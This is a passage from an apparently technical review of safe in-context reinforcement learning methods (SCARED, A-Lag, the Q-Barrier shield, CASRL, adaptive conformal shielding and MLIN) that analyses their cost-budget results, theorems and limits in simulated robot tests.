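The paper doesn't prove that the updates ever settle. Its theorem also assumes a single training task and a policy fully optimized at each update, whereas a trained network only approximates that policy and has to act in tasks it has never seen. The theorem therefore shows that SCARED has the right target but gives no guarantee for the first episode of a new task.

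The published pseudocode is stricter than the theorem in that it penalizes every recorded episode whose actual cost exceeded the budget, even if the average cost is within it. The delivery robot's best mixture would trigger this penalty in one episode out of five, because a single contact exceeds the budget of 0.2. The code therefore pushes the agent towards a policy that rarely exceeds the budget.

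### The test environments

Moeini and colleagues' simplest test is SafeDarkRoom, a 9-by-9 grid with one goal and 25 obstacles. The agent sees only its own position. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode, and incurs a cost of 1 each time it steps on an obstacle. It has at most 30 steps per episode and spends 50 episodes in the same room.

Nearly a third of the cells contain obstacles, and the agent can discover each one only by stepping on it. Each contact gives the agent almost no information about the other cells, so even an agent that adapts immediately will keep incurring costs while it explores. Fast adaptation can prevent only repeat contacts with the same obstacle.

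Two further tests, with simulated robots called Point and Car, use the same idea in continuous space, with the sensors that normally detect goals and hazards turned off. In the last two tests, HalfCheetah and Ant, a simulated robot earns more reward for running faster but incurs a cost whenever it exceeds a hidden speed limit. The agent learns much more from a single violation in these two tests than in the room, because every higher speed is also over the limit. Early adaptation should therefore prevent more harm in them.

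The room and navigation tests also include a deliberate distribution shift. Goals and obstacles tend to be near the centre, where the agent starts, during training, but near the edges during testing. The probability of placing one in a cell at distance $D$ from the centre is proportional to $e^{-0.5D}$ in training and $e^{0.5D}$ in testing. A corner of the 9 by 9 grid is therefore about a tenth as likely to be chosen as a cell next to the centre in training, and about ten times as likely in testing.

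Moeini and colleagues argue that this requires extrapolation, whereas earlier tests only moved the goal to a new cell between familiar ones. They prove that the two distributions become completely separate as the constant in the exponent grows. But at the value they used, 0.5, the distributions for a goal still overlap by about half, and any cell could contain an obstacle in training. The shift makes rare layouts common but doesn't introduce a new kind of hazard. The speed tests have no such shift, because their limits are new values from the same range used in training.

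### SCARED's results

The main baseline is Safe AD, which applies algorithm distillation to the learning histories of a safe reinforcement learning algorithm. Moeini and colleagues generated these histories with PPO-Lagrangian, which combines PPO with a Lagrange multiplier and had been tested by Ray and colleagues. Safe AD receives the remaining budget and a target for the reward over the rest of the episode.

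In SafeDarkRoom, both methods earned more return and incurred less cost as the episodes went on. SCARED improved much faster, even though it used about 1 million steps of experience and 6 million weights, compared with 4 million steps and 25 million weights for Safe AD. In the two navigation tests, SCARED improved in the same way but Safe AD failed. SCARED also earned more return when it had a larger budget, whereas Safe AD's behaviour did not clearly depend on its budget.

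The training data may explain much of Safe AD's failure. In the continuous tests, all of its training histories came from runs with a cost limit of zero, so it had no examples of how an agent should use a higher limit. Moeini and colleagues also tried training on histories from a skilled policy with random errors added, which are easier to produce. The resulting model did not adapt to the new rooms, probably because those histories don't show an agent learning to avoid obstacles.

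Safe AD sometimes avoided costs only because it did very little. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) report in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* that this original version never incurred a cost in HalfCheetah, but its return was negative in every episode.

In the study of the Q-Barrier shield, SCARED had a mean cost of 1.66 per episode and a mean return of 0.62 in SafeDarkRoom, with budgets from 1 to 15. With budgets from 0 to 5, its mean cost was 1.84 in HalfCheetah and 1.34 in Ant. These mean costs are well below the average budgets. But Kwon and colleagues found that SCARED was too cautious in SafeDarkRoom when the budget was small. With a budget near 1, its total return over all episodes of a test was under 10, while the shielded version earned more than 40 and stayed within the budget.

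Two other baselines, SafeMeta and a version of MAML with a cost penalty, adapt by changing their weights. Neither improved much from one episode to the next. In the speed tests, SafeMeta's return stayed near 210 with a mean cost of about 2.5. The MAML version's cost stayed below 1, but its return was negative.

### A teacher that searches and then exploits

In their paper on algorithm distillation, Kwon and colleagues asked whether Safe AD would perform better if it imitated more suitable examples. A learning algorithm's history shows its policy improving, but not how to search for an unknown goal at low cost or how to act when little of the budget is left. They therefore wrote a teacher program that does both and trained the network to imitate it.

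The teacher has the same information as the network and doesn't know where the goal or hazards are. It searches until something reveals the task, and then exploits what it has found:

| Test | How the teacher searches | What ends the search | What it does afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | Tries new moves, more often when more budget is left, and never repeats a move that incurred a cost | The first reward | Takes the shortest known path without a cost |
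| PointGoal and CarGoal | Drives through a grid of points and avoids known hazards more strictly when less than half the budget is left | The first reward | Drives to the estimated position of the goal |
| HalfCheetah and Ant | Runs faster every 25 steps while the budget allows it | The first cost | Runs at the fastest speed whose cost fits the budget |

In DarkRoom, the teacher tries an untested move with probability $0.1+0.9B/15$, where $B$ is the remaining budget. With the full budget of 15, it always tries one, and with 3 left, it tries one 28 percent of the time. Otherwise it waits, but never more than twice in a row.

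This teacher adapts within an episode, so it gives the network examples of adaptation to imitate. As soon as the running robot exceeds the speed limit, for example, the teacher returns it to the last speed that incurred no cost. But once the teacher has a rough estimate of the limit, it deliberately runs the robot slightly above it for as long as the budget allows. In the navigation tests, it drives through a known hazard to avoid a long detour if more than half its budget is left. The expected-cost standard permits this, but a network that imitates the teacher perfectly will keep taking actions already known to be hazardous.

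The teacher sometimes goes over its budget too. Kwon and colleagues recorded histories from a strong and a weaker version of it, and the main training data contain equal numbers from each. The strong version went over budget in 5 to 13 percent of episodes, depending on the test, and the weaker one in 5 to 33 percent.

### Training with different budgets

Kwon and colleagues compared a set of teacher histories that all started with the largest budget with a set in which each history had a randomly chosen budget. The random budgets gave the network a much wider range of examples. When the researchers divided the possible combinations of remaining budget and future reward into 400 groups, the fixed-budget histories from DarkRoom fell into 179 of the groups, while the random-budget histories fell into all 400.

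In DarkRoom, training with varied budgets increased Safe AD's final return by 0.167, reduced its mean cost by about 0.8 per episode and reduced the share of episodes over budget by 8.5 percentage points. Return and cost also improved in HalfCheetah. In PointGoal and CarGoal, Safe AD's return nearly doubled, but its cost rose in both. The comparison favours varied budgets because the tests used varied budgets too. A network trained only on episodes that start with a budget of 15 has had little training in starting with a budget of 2.

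### A price that rises after an overspent episode

Kwon and colleagues' second change is A-Lag (Action-level Lagrangian), which adjusts the network's behaviour after deployment without changing its weights. A small additional part of the network predicts the immediate cost $\hat c$ of each action. A-Lag then lowers the probability of costly actions:

$$\pi_\lambda(A)\;\propto\;\pi_\theta(A)\,e^{-\lambda\hat c(A)}$$

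Here $\pi_\theta$ is the network's original policy and $\lambda$ is the price of predicted cost. The price starts at zero and changes only between episodes:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\lambda_k+\eta\,\frac{G_c(\tau_k)-d}{B_{\max}}$$

$B_{\max}$ is the largest budget used in training, and $\lambda$ stays between zero and a maximum that the researchers set for each test. Going over budget in one episode raises $\lambda$ for the next, and staying under budget lowers it.

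Suppose the delivery robot would move forward 70 percent of the time and sideways 30 percent. Moving forward has a predicted cost of 3, on a scale based on how much costs varied in training, and moving sideways has a predicted cost of 0. With the settings from DarkRoom, an episode that exceeds its cost budget by 3 raises the weight on predicted cost from 0 to 0.2. If nothing else changes, the robot then moves forward 56 percent of the time. At the maximum weight of 1, it moves forward 10 percent of the time.

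Kwon and colleagues prove that raising the price can never increase the average predicted cost of the next action, if the context stays the same:

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[\hat c]=-\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_\lambda}(\hat c)\le 0$$

The actual cost of an episode can still go up, because different actions lead to different situations and the prediction covers only the next step. For example, if the robot turns into a narrow passage that will force it onto glass three steps later, the predicted cost of the turn is zero.

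The table compares Safe AD, trained on the teacher's histories, with A-Lag on new tasks. Excess cost is how far an episode's cost exceeds its budget, or zero if it doesn't, averaged over all episodes. Final return is the average return over the last three episodes.

| Test | Final return, Safe AD → A-Lag | Mean cost per episode | Episodes over budget | Mean excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | 0.894 → 0.832 | 3.85 → 3.45 | 22.9% → 18.0% | 0.60 → 0.39 |
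| PointGoal | 0.173 → 0.164 | 10.04 → 9.69 | 13.9% → 13.7% | 4.20 → 3.88 |
| CarGoal | 0.489 → 0.461 | 14.77 → 11.80 | 20.7% → 16.4% | 5.84 → 3.99 |
| HalfCheetah | 206.7 → 218.5 | 3.70 → 3.59 | 12.3% → 15.8% | 2.46 → 1.99 |
| Ant | 350.9 → 286.4 | 5.55 → 4.08 | 35.6% → 18.4% | 2.17 → 2.23 |

A-Lag had a lower mean cost in all five tests and a lower final return in four, but the price did not cause all of these differences. Kwon and colleagues also ran A-Lag's network with the price held at zero. That network had learned to choose actions in the same way as Safe AD, so the two should differ only through random variation in training. In Ant, A-Lag's network with the price at zero was over budget in 21.0 percent of episodes, compared with 35.6 percent for Safe AD. Most of the apparent improvement in Ant was therefore present without the price. Adding the price reduced violations slightly further,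 to 18.4 percent, but increased the mean cost from 3.54 to 4.08.

The comparison with a zero price is the fairer test of A-Lag. The price had a consistent but modest benefit, reducing the share of episodes over budget by 0.2 to 3.7 percentage points in every test and the mean cost in every test except Ant.

Some of that benefit would be available without adapting the penalty weight. Kwon and colleagues compared A-Lag with a fixed weight chosen on training tasks. The adaptive weight lowered the violation rate by 1 to 2.3 percentage points in DarkRoom, CarGoal and HalfCheetah, made no difference in PointGoal, and raised the rate by 1 point in Ant. The two weights also differed in average size, so even these small differences may not come from adaptation.

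The results also depend on the training data. A-Lag had a lower mean cost than Safe AD in 16 of the 25 combinations of test and teacher quality. The worst result was in Ant with only the weaker teacher, where A-Lag's mean cost was 18.95 and Safe AD's was 6.15.

### Why a low mean cost can be misleading

Earlier studies of safe in-context learning judged safety by mean cost. Kwon and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because an agent with a low mean cost can still exceed its budget often or by a large amount. For example, suppose two robots each have a budget of 5 per episode. The first incurs a cost of 4 in every episode, so it never exceeds its budget. The second incurs no cost in eight episodes out of ten and a cost of 15 in the other two. Its mean cost is 3, lower than the first robot's, but it exceeds its budget in 20 percent of episodes.

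In HalfCheetah, A-Lag's mean cost was slightly lower than Safe AD's, but A-Lag went over budget in 15.8 percent of episodes, compared with 12.3 percent for Safe AD. A-Lag's violations were smaller, averaging about 13 over budget compared with 20 for Safe AD, so its excess cost was also lower.

Excess cost combines how often an agent goes over budget with how far:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[[G_c-d]_+\big]=\Pr(G_c>d)\times\mathbb{E}[G_c-d\mid G_c>d]$$

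In Ant, A-Lag was over budget about half as often as Safe AD, but by about 12 each time, compared with 6 for Safe AD. Both methods therefore had an excess cost of about 2.2.

The better measure depends on the harm. Excess cost is a sensible measure if the cost is wear on a robot's joints, since twice the excess does roughly twice the damage. The violation rate matters more if going over budget at all burns out a motor, and in that case A-Lag's result in Ant is better than Safe AD's.

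An agent that does nothing useful can also score well on both measures. Kwon and colleagues tested CDT (Constrained Decision Transformer), a related method that also takes a target return and a budget. In DarkRoom, it had the lowest violation rate of the methods they compared, at 10.8 percent, but its final return was only 0.010 because it had not learned to find the goal.

### The first episode

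In SafeDarkRoom, costs fell from one episode to the next for both SCARED and Safe AD. In Kwon and colleagues' tests, A-Lag's violation rate and excess cost dropped after the first episode in all five environments. The agents became safer with experience, but most of this evidence shows adaptation across episodes rather than within them. The context carries over when the environment resets, so the agent starts the second episode with a full episode of experience in the same task.

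A-Lag's penalty starts at zero and does not change until the first episode ends, so during that episode the robot behaves exactly as it would without the penalty. Any adaptation within the episode has to come from the context and the remaining budget, both of which Safe AD also has.

SCARED's context holds all 1,500 steps of its 50 episodes in SafeDarkRoom. SCARED performed worse when Moeini and colleagues reduced the context to 150 steps, or five full-length episodes, so some of its performance depends on information from much earlier episodes. Kwon and colleagues' networks have shorter contexts. In DarkRoom they read 100 steps, so after about three full episodes they no longer have a record of where they hit an obstacle. A-Lag's penalty weight lasts longer, but it records only that earlier episodes had high costs.

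In some tests, an agent's cost per episode can fall because its episodes get shorter, even if it hasn't learned where the hazards are. SCARED's episodes in SafeDarkRoom, for example, end when the agent reaches the goal. Suppose an agent steps on an obstacle once every 10 steps on average, both before and after it learns where the goal is. If it takes 30 steps in its first episode and 8 once it knows where the goal is, its expected cost per episode falls from 3 to 0.8. The cost per step would stay at 0.1, which would show that the agent is no better at avoiding obstacles.

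The speed tests are more informative because an episode's cost depends directly on whether the agent keeps to the limit. In both HalfCheetah and Ant, the cost of Safe AD and A-Lag dropped sharply after the first episode. In HalfCheetah, return dropped at the same time, as would happen if the agents had found the limit and slowed down. But the per-episode results don't show whether any slowdown began right after the first violation or only after the reset.

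Neither Moeini and colleagues nor Kwon and colleagues give a figure for the cost of the first episode or break costs down by step. In Ant, A-Lag went over budget in 18.4 percent of episodes over ten-episode runs, and the first episode was worse than the later ones. The average would be about the same if A-Lag went over budget in every first episode and in about 9 percent of later ones. In HalfCheetah, the mean cost of 3.59 per episode adds up to about 36 over ten episodes, so the expected cost of the first episode could be anywhere from about 4 to 36, compared with an average budget of 7.5.

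Both papers define safety as keeping the expected cost of every episode, including the first, within the budget, but these figures don't show whether the agents did so. Results for the Q-Barrier shield suggest that the first episode can differ considerably from the average. In the Point and Car tests, the shield initially had a higher cost than SCARED alone, but its cost was lower from the third episode onwards in Point and from the second in Car.

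Two additional measurements would show how much the agents adapt within an episode. One is the cost per step in the first episode, before and after the first violation. The other is the cost when researchers erase the context at every reset, so that the agent can read only the current episode's history. Comparing that cost with the cost incurred by a network that reads no history would show how much harm within-episode adaptation prevents.

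## Checking each action before it is taken

SCARED's network receives its remaining budget as an input, but it can still choose an action that is likely to overspend it. A shield is a separate check that runs before the robot moves. The policy proposes one or more actions, and the shield estimates how dangerous each one is, then blocks, replaces or down-weights the dangerous ones. The hand-coded rule that makes a helicopter climb when it gets too near the ground is a simple shield, and ISDAC's rule for replacing actions with low safety values is a more elaborate one.

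A shield can adapt during an episode, and so change the robot's behaviour, even if the policy stays fixed. Suppose the delivery robot's policy always drives forward from a certain spot. At step 12 this leads to glass, and the shield raises its estimate of the danger. When the robot returns to the spot at step 40, the policy proposes "forward" again, but the shield blocks it.

Like any agent that learns from contact, a shielded agent still makes the first contact with a hazard. If the hazards are invisible, as the glass is, the shield must learn where costs occur. If the hazards are visible but the floor may be slippery, the shield must learn how the robot moves.

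### Comparing predicted cost with the remaining budget

Q-Barrier, the shield that Kwon and colleagues added to SCARED, deals with hidden costs. At each step it considers a set of candidate actions. In the dark room these are all the possible moves, and for the simulated robots they are eight actions sampled from the policy. Four networks, called critics, read the robot's history and predict the total cost from now until the end of the episode if the robot takes a given action. The shield uses the highest of the four predictions, $\hat Q_C(A)$, so a single critic that underestimates the danger can't get an action through. It then compares this prediction with the remaining budget $B$:

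$$w(A)=\pi_\theta(A)\,e^{-[\hat Q_C(A)-B]_+}$$

Here $\pi_\theta(A)$ is the policy's probability for the action and, as in SCARED's penalty, the brackets count only overspending. An action that fits the budget keeps its full weight, and each unit of predicted overspending divides the weight by about 2.7. Dividing the weights by their sum turns them into probabilities. For sampled actions, the formula leaves out $\pi_\theta(A)$ because sampling already favours actions with a high $\pi_\theta(A)$.

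For example, suppose the delivery robot has 3 left in its budget, and its policy gives three moves equal probability:

| Move | Predicted cost | Overspending | Weight relative to the policy | New probability | New probability if the budget were 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 71% | 87% |
| Forward | 4 | 1 | 0.37 | 26% | 12% |
| Right | 6 | 3 | 0.05 | 4% | 2% |

A contact can affect the shield in two ways. It reduces the remaining budget from 3 to 2, which makes the shield stricter, as the last column shows. It is also added to the history that the critics take as input. If the robot went left and hit glass, the predicted cost of going left might rise from 1 to 5. The probabilities would then be about 24 percent for left, 67 percent for forward and 9 percent for right, so the robot would probably choose a different action on the next step.

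Kwon and colleagues ran a more lenient version of this formula, which multiplies the remaining budget by 1.25 in the dark room and the speed tests, and by 1.5 in the Point and Car navigation tests. If the critics' estimates are in the same units as the budget, a factor of 1.5 turns a budget of 3 into 4.5. The forward move then carries no penalty, and the probabilities are 45, 45 and 10 percent.

Q-Barrier predicts cost to the end of the episode, while A-Lag uses only the immediate cost. Q-Barrier can therefore discourage a harmless-looking turn that leads to glass a few steps later. It also lets the robot incur cost up to its budget. In the dark room, Kwon and colleagues compared this rule with one that penalizes all predicted cost, however much budget is left. At the same penalty strength, Q-Barrier's rule had a higher return (0.77 versus 0.63) and a slightly lower cost (1.75 versus 1.83).

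A stricter version removes every candidate action predicted to exceed the cost limit. If that removes all of them, it takes the one with the lowest predicted cost. It performed much like the softer version in most tests, but in HalfCheetah it had both a higher return and a higher cost. Blocking actions outright is not always safer than making them less likely, because a small prediction error can put an action on the wrong side of a strict limit.

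### A bound that covers one step

Kwon and colleagues prove a theorem about the margin, which is the remaining budget minus the predicted cost of an action. Let $m_t(A)$ be the margin of the action the robot takes, and $m_{t+1}$ the largest margin among the candidates at the next step. Then

$$m_{t+1}\;\ge\;m_t(A)-\Delta_t-L\varepsilon$$

The error $\Delta_t$ is how far the critics' prediction fell below the cost the robot then incurred plus the predicted cost of what follows. The other error comes from the learned model of how the robot's situation changes, whose prediction is off by at most $\varepsilon$. $L$ is how strongly such a difference affects the critics' predictions. If the robot goes left with a margin of 2 and the errors add up to 0.5, at least one action at the next step will have a margin of 1.5 or more.

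This does not certify the whole run. Under the theorem, the candidates will include a suitable action, but the soft shield may pick another one. An extension of the theorem to a full episode allows the robot to exceed its budget by at most the sum of all the errors, plus a term for each time it picks an action with more than the lowest predicted cost. The speed tests last 200 steps, so an error of 0.05 per step would allow the robot to exceed its budget by 10, twice the largest budget in those tests.

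The errors were not negligible in practice. Kwon and colleagues checked how often the critics' prediction was at least as high as the cost that followed plus the predicted cost after that. The check gave later costs slightly less weight. This held in about 90 percent of steps in Point, Car and Ant, but in only 72 percent in the dark room and 71 percent in HalfCheetah. Taking the highest of four predictions raised the rate in the dark room and Car but slightly lowered it in Point and HalfCheetah.

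### Q-Barrier's results

The main comparison with SCARED covers 100 test tasks in each environment, with a different budget for each. A second comparison varies the budget systematically and averages over all episodes:

| Test | Mean cost per episode, SCARED → Q-Barrier | Change in mean cost across budgets | Change in total return across budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 1.66 → 0.87 | −44% | +54% |
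| Ant | 1.34 → 0.34 | −74% | +31% |
| HalfCheetah | 1.84 → 0.35 | −81% | −39% |
| Point | 4.00 → 2.99 (from episode 3) | −2% | +36% |
| Car | 2.95 → 2.37 (from episode 2) | −1% | +10% |

In Point and Car, the averages in the first column of results leave out the early episodes, in which the shielded robot had a higher cost than SCARED. Over all 15 episodes, the reduction in cost almost disappears. If both comparisons describe similar runs, the shielded robot's cost was about 12 higher over the first two episodes in Point, and between 7 and 8 higher in the first episode in Car. Budgets in these tests ranged from 10 to 50, so the robot may still have stayed within them. But the shield increased harm when the robot knew least about its task.

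Kwon and colleagues note that the early costs came with a higher return. A likely reason is that the shield doesn't discourage costs within the budget, so a robot with a large budget can take risks and hit things while exploring. The critics also have little history to work from at the start of a task, so their predictions are less reliable when the robot needs them most.

In the dark room, both return and cost improved, but part of the lower cost probably comes from shorter episodes, since an episode ends when the robot reaches the goal. The shielded robot reached the goal in 90 percent of episodes, and SCARED did so in 62 percent.

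HalfCheetah's lower cost came with a drop in mean return from 253 to 154. Kwon and colleagues link this caution to the learned model, whose prediction errors were larger on HalfCheetah than in any other test. In about 20 percent of the decisions the robot made with budget remaining, none of the candidates passed the check, and sampling 16 candidates instead of 8 hardly helped. Yet the actual cost averaged 0.35 per episode against an average budget of 2.5, so many of these rejections must have been false alarms.

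The shielded network also had extra training, in which it learned to predict its next internal state, reward and cost. A further experiment in the dark room separates this training from the shield:

| Version | Mean return | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| SCARED | 0.63 | 1.66 |
| Extra training, no shield | 0.81 | 2.00 |
| Shield, no extra training | 0.77 | 1.75 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.92 |

Neither change reduced the cost on its own, but together they nearly halved it. A shield therefore seems to need a good representation of the task before it can tell costly actions from harmless ones. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the shield's effect at deployment, because in the dark room the shield also influenced the robot's actions during training. It also doesn't separate adaptation within an episode from adaptation across episodes, because the critics' input history includes earlier episodes.

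### Runs that outlast the training context

The shield's predictions can also get worse as a run goes on. The Point and Car networks had trained on histories of 1,500 steps, or about 20 episodes. Kwon and colleagues ran them for 100 episodes, always giving them the latest 1,500 steps. In Point, the cost per episode rose from 1.7 in episode 20 to 11.5 in episode 100. In Car, the cost was only 0.2 in episode 50, but the return had fallen from 0.91 in episode 20 to 0.04, so the robot was achieving almost nothing.

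A dark-room experiment shows a similar trade-off. A network trained on 300-step histories adapted faster than one trained on 1,500-step histories, with a cost of 1.1 versus 2.4 in episode 10. By episode 50, the 300-step network's cost had risen to 4.7, while the other's had fallen to 0.6.

The shield was active throughout these runs and did not stop the decline. The policy and the critics share an encoder, the network that summarizes the history. If the encoder summarizes a long run poorly, the policy can propose bad actions while the critics underestimate their cost. A shield with a separate source of information might catch some of these errors.

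### Planning with a model of the current episode

Sometimes an agent can see a hazard but doesn't know how the hazard, or the agent itself, will move. *Context-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Environments* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a healthcare robot that must bring medicine to a patient without touching them. The patient may move differently from one delivery to the next, so the robot has to work out the pattern during the delivery.

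CASRL (context-aware safe reinforcement learning) predicts the next state by adding a correction to a general prediction from a fixed prior model, which may come from a simulator or from physics. The correction is a network's prediction of the prior model's error, based on the full history of the current episode. The network also estimates its own uncertainty. The history starts empty in every episode, so any adaptation based on it happens within the episode.

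At each step, CASRL does the following:

1. It generates many possible sequences of actions and simulates each one repeatedly with the combined model.
2. It penalizes a sequence for every step at which the probability of an unsafe state exceeds a limit. The penalty is at least as large as the most reward the robot could earn, so no amount of reward makes up for it.
3. It repeats the check with the prior model alone and adds the same penalty if that model predicts danger.
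4. It compares the sequences by their average score over the worst outcomes, using the CVaR measure described earlier, and takes the first action of the best one. Then it plans again.

CASRL checks whole plans instead of a separate policy's proposals, but it uses new evidence as an adaptive shield does. The check in step 3 protects the robot while the learned part is still unreliable, but the prior model it uses never adapts. If that model wrongly predicts that a safe plan is dangerous, the robot will keep avoiding the plan however much evidence it collects.

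In one test, a cart had to swing a pole upright without letting it swing too far. The length of the pole and the masses of the pole and cart changed before each episode. Chen and colleagues report that CASRL was considerably safer than earlier methods. They also found that the prior model's check reduced violations most early in training, and that part of the gain came from knowledge supplied in advance rather than from adaptation.

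CASRL assumes that the designer has specified which states are unsafe and that conditions change only between episodes. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that forecasts how conditions will change and sets safety constraints for them in advance, and it describes CASRL as one of the closest earlier methods.

### Learning how the robot moves

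Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues apply a similar idea to a shield in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025, revised 2026). Their simulated robots can sense obstacles but not physical conditions such as gravity, friction and mass, which change at every reset. Because what a robot learns about friction in one episode doesn't help it predict friction in the next, this design comes closer than any in the previous section to testing adaptation within an episode.

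The shield predicts the next state with a function encoder, which combines a few fixed networks $g_i$:

$$\hat s_{t+1}=\sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i\,g_i(s_t,a_t)$$

The networks learn beforehand from 1,000 episodes under varied conditions. In a new episode, only the coefficients $b_i$ change. The robot chooses the values that best fit the movements it has observed so far, which requires little computation. The navigation tests used only three coefficients.

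Suppose the delivery robot can see the glass but doesn't know how slippery the floor is. With a single coefficient $b$, the network might predict that a forward command moves the robot 10 centimetres on a normal floor. If the last three commands moved it 6, 7 and 5 centimetres, the best fit is $b=0.6$, and the shield predicts that the next command will move it 6 centimetres. The policy also receives the coefficient, so it can adapt too.

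### Setting a margin from past errors

Even a good prediction can be wrong by enough to cause a collision, so the shield adds a safety margin. It sets the size of the margin by conformal prediction, a method that uses the errors of past predictions to limit the next one. If the robot has recorded $t$ errors and accepts a failure probability of $\delta$, the limit $\Gamma$ is the error in position $q$ when they are sorted from smallest to largest, where

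$$q=\lceil (t+1)(1-\delta)\rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 100 errors and $\delta=0.02$, the limit is the 99th smallest error. The next error will be no larger than this with a probability of at least 98 percent, provided that it is the same kind of error as the others. The shield uses an adaptive version, which adjusts the limit as new errors arrive.

The robot must stay at least a distance $d$ from every obstacle. An action passes if the predicted distance is greater than $d+2\Gamma$. The margin is doubled because the prediction may be wrong about both the robot's position and the obstacle's. If the robot must keep 20 centimetres away and $\Gamma$ is 5 centimetres, the predicted distance has to exceed 30 centimetres. An action with a predicted distance of 34 centimetres passes, but the shield would block it if $\Gamma$ were 8 centimetres.

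The shield checks actions only when a preliminary test finds the robot in possible danger, which happened 6 to 23 percent of the time in the original experiments. It then samples several actions from the policy and chooses at random among the safest that pass. If none passes, it takes the one with the highest safety score. The extra computation added at most about 0.3 seconds to an episode.

For the first 100 steps after every reset, the robot collects errors and the shield applies no margin. The robot is therefore least protected when it knows least about the physical conditions. In an episode of 1,000 steps, this period takes up a tenth of the episode.

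### The conditions behind the guarantee

Kwon and colleagues prove that, over an infinitely long run, the average share of unsafe steps is at most

$$\delta+\bar\epsilon\,(1-\delta)$$

where $\bar\epsilon$ is the long-run share of steps at which no action passes the check. With $\delta=0.02$ and no passing action in 5 percent of steps, the limit is 6.9 percent. The proof relies on several assumptions:

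- The physical conditions stay the same for the whole episode, and the order of the prediction errors carries no information.
- The robot's state reveals its own position and the positions of nearby obstacles, so the guarantee would not cover invisible glass.
- Safety changes gradually with the robot's position, without sudden jumps.
- The shield samples enough actions to find a safe one whenever there is one.

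The first assumption is the hardest to satisfy. A robot that has crossed an open area slowly may have recorded only small errors, which are a poor guide to how far it will slide when it brakes next to an obstacle. The result also does not apply to any particular episode, because it is an average over an infinite run. Such an average gives no weight to the first 100 steps, although they may contain much of the harm.

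Even when every assumption holds and a safe action is always available, a 2 percent limit allows an average of 20 unsafe steps in 1,000. During training, a standard constrained algorithm without the shield already kept unsafe steps below 2 percent in five of the eight combinations of robot and task.

### Tests with changing physical conditions

In the tests, Point and Car robots have to reach goals, press buttons, push objects or drive in circles. To test unseen conditions, Kwon and colleagues multiplied each physical parameter by a value between 0.15 and 0.3 or between 1.7 and 2.5, and added two hazards in most tasks. They plot the violation rates but don't tabulate them. In the plots from the original experiments, the full method had a low violation rate and a high return in all four tasks. Two standard algorithms earned high returns but often violated the constraints, and a third was safe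 but often failed to learn the task.

The full method also adds a training term that discourages actions with a high predicted long-term cost, so the shield may not account for all of the improvement. The training results separate the effects of the two changes. The table shows the percentage of steps that were unsafe near the end of training, and its last column gives the range across shields that sampled between 5 and 50 actions.

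| Robot and task | PPO-Lagrangian | With the safety term | With the safety term and the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goal | 3.35 | 2.79 | 2.60–2.86 |
| Point, button | 2.94 | 2.44 | 2.67–3.12 |
| Point, push | 1.15 | 0.59 | 0.82–1.27 |
| Point, circle | 13.38 | 2.15 | 2.03–4.25 |
| Car, goal | 3.36 | 3.60 | 3.43–3.79 |
| Car, button | 3.58 | 3.78 | 2.64–3.35 |
| Car, push | 1.14 | 0.99 | 1.01–1.48 |
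| Car, circle | 2.57 | 1.74 | 0.93–1.49 |

The shield reduced violations at every setting in only two of the eight rows, and increased them at every setting in three. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between training runs. Kwon and colleagues attribute the inconsistent results partly to prediction errors. Large errors widen the margin and can make the shield rank a dangerous action above a safe one. The shield may be more useful in unfamiliar conditions, where the policy's training is a poorer guide. In the plots for unseen conditions, the full method did somewhat better than either the shield or the safety term alone.

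None of the experiments turns off online inference while keeping everything else the same, for example by fixing the coefficients at their average values. Three comparisons give less direct evidence about its value.

In the first, Kwon and colleagues gave one version of the policy the true physical parameters and gave another the few coefficients inferred during the episode. The two performed similarly in most tasks, so the coefficients can replace the true parameters in those tasks. This doesn't show how much either kind of information improves safety.

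The second comparison replaced the function encoder with a transformer that inferred the conditions from 100 steps. Violations increased and return fell on both familiar and unseen parameters. This is the best evidence that the quality of online inference matters, but it compares a good estimate with a worse one rather than with no estimate, and the policy also received the worse estimate.

In one test, the HalfCheetah robot had to stay below a speed limit while 14 properties of its body and the ground varied. The full method balanced return and violations better than a standard algorithm, even though that algorithm was given the true values of those properties. The advantage must therefore have come from the safety term, the shield or the way the coefficients represent the conditions, rather than from having more information about them.

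A related experiment suggests a limit to what faster inference could achieve. Kwon and colleagues trained six safe reinforcement learning algorithms with the Point robot, first under fixed physical conditions and then under conditions that changed every episode. They gave the algorithms the exact values of these conditions each time, so the algorithms had nothing to infer. The total cost still rose from 18.0 to 38.4, and the return fell from 25.9 to 16.5. Some of the new conditions may have been harder to drive in, but an agent also has to learn what to do under each set of conditions, even if it can identify them immediately.

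## Knowledge of danger acquired before the first step

Most of the agents described so far bring some knowledge of danger into a new task. The shield that infers physical conditions uses networks trained on 1,000 earlier episodes, and Mitta and colleagues' agents start with a prior over where their moves lead. If an agent has few accidents, this earlier knowledge, adaptation, or both may be the reason.

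The ten-step corridor shows how the two combine. Suppose again that one lane contains glass and that a sign points to the safe lane 80 percent of the time, but that only some robots can read it. The expected number of contacts is:

| | Never adapts | Leaves after one contact |
|---|---|---|
| Can't read the sign | 5 | 0.5 |
| Follows the sign | 2 | 0.2 |

Reading the sign prevents 3 contacts for a robot that never adapts, but only 0.3 for a robot that does. The share of safety that comes from adaptation therefore has no single value. An experiment has to test all four combinations of sign reading and adaptation, or at least compare two agents that differ in only one of them.

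### An instinct that does not learn

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts*, Grbic and Risi (2020) put the two kinds of knowledge in separate networks. During the task, a policy network learns where the goal is. An instinct network, whose weights stay fixed during the task, can weaken or redirect the policy's actions. They compare the instinct network to the fear of snakes and spiders in six-month-old infants, and call the whole system Meta-Learned Instinctual Networks (MLIN).

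For each direction of movement, the instinct network outputs an action of its own, $a_i$, and a number $s$ between 0 and 1. The agent's actual movement is

$$a=s\,a_p+(1-s)\,a_i$$

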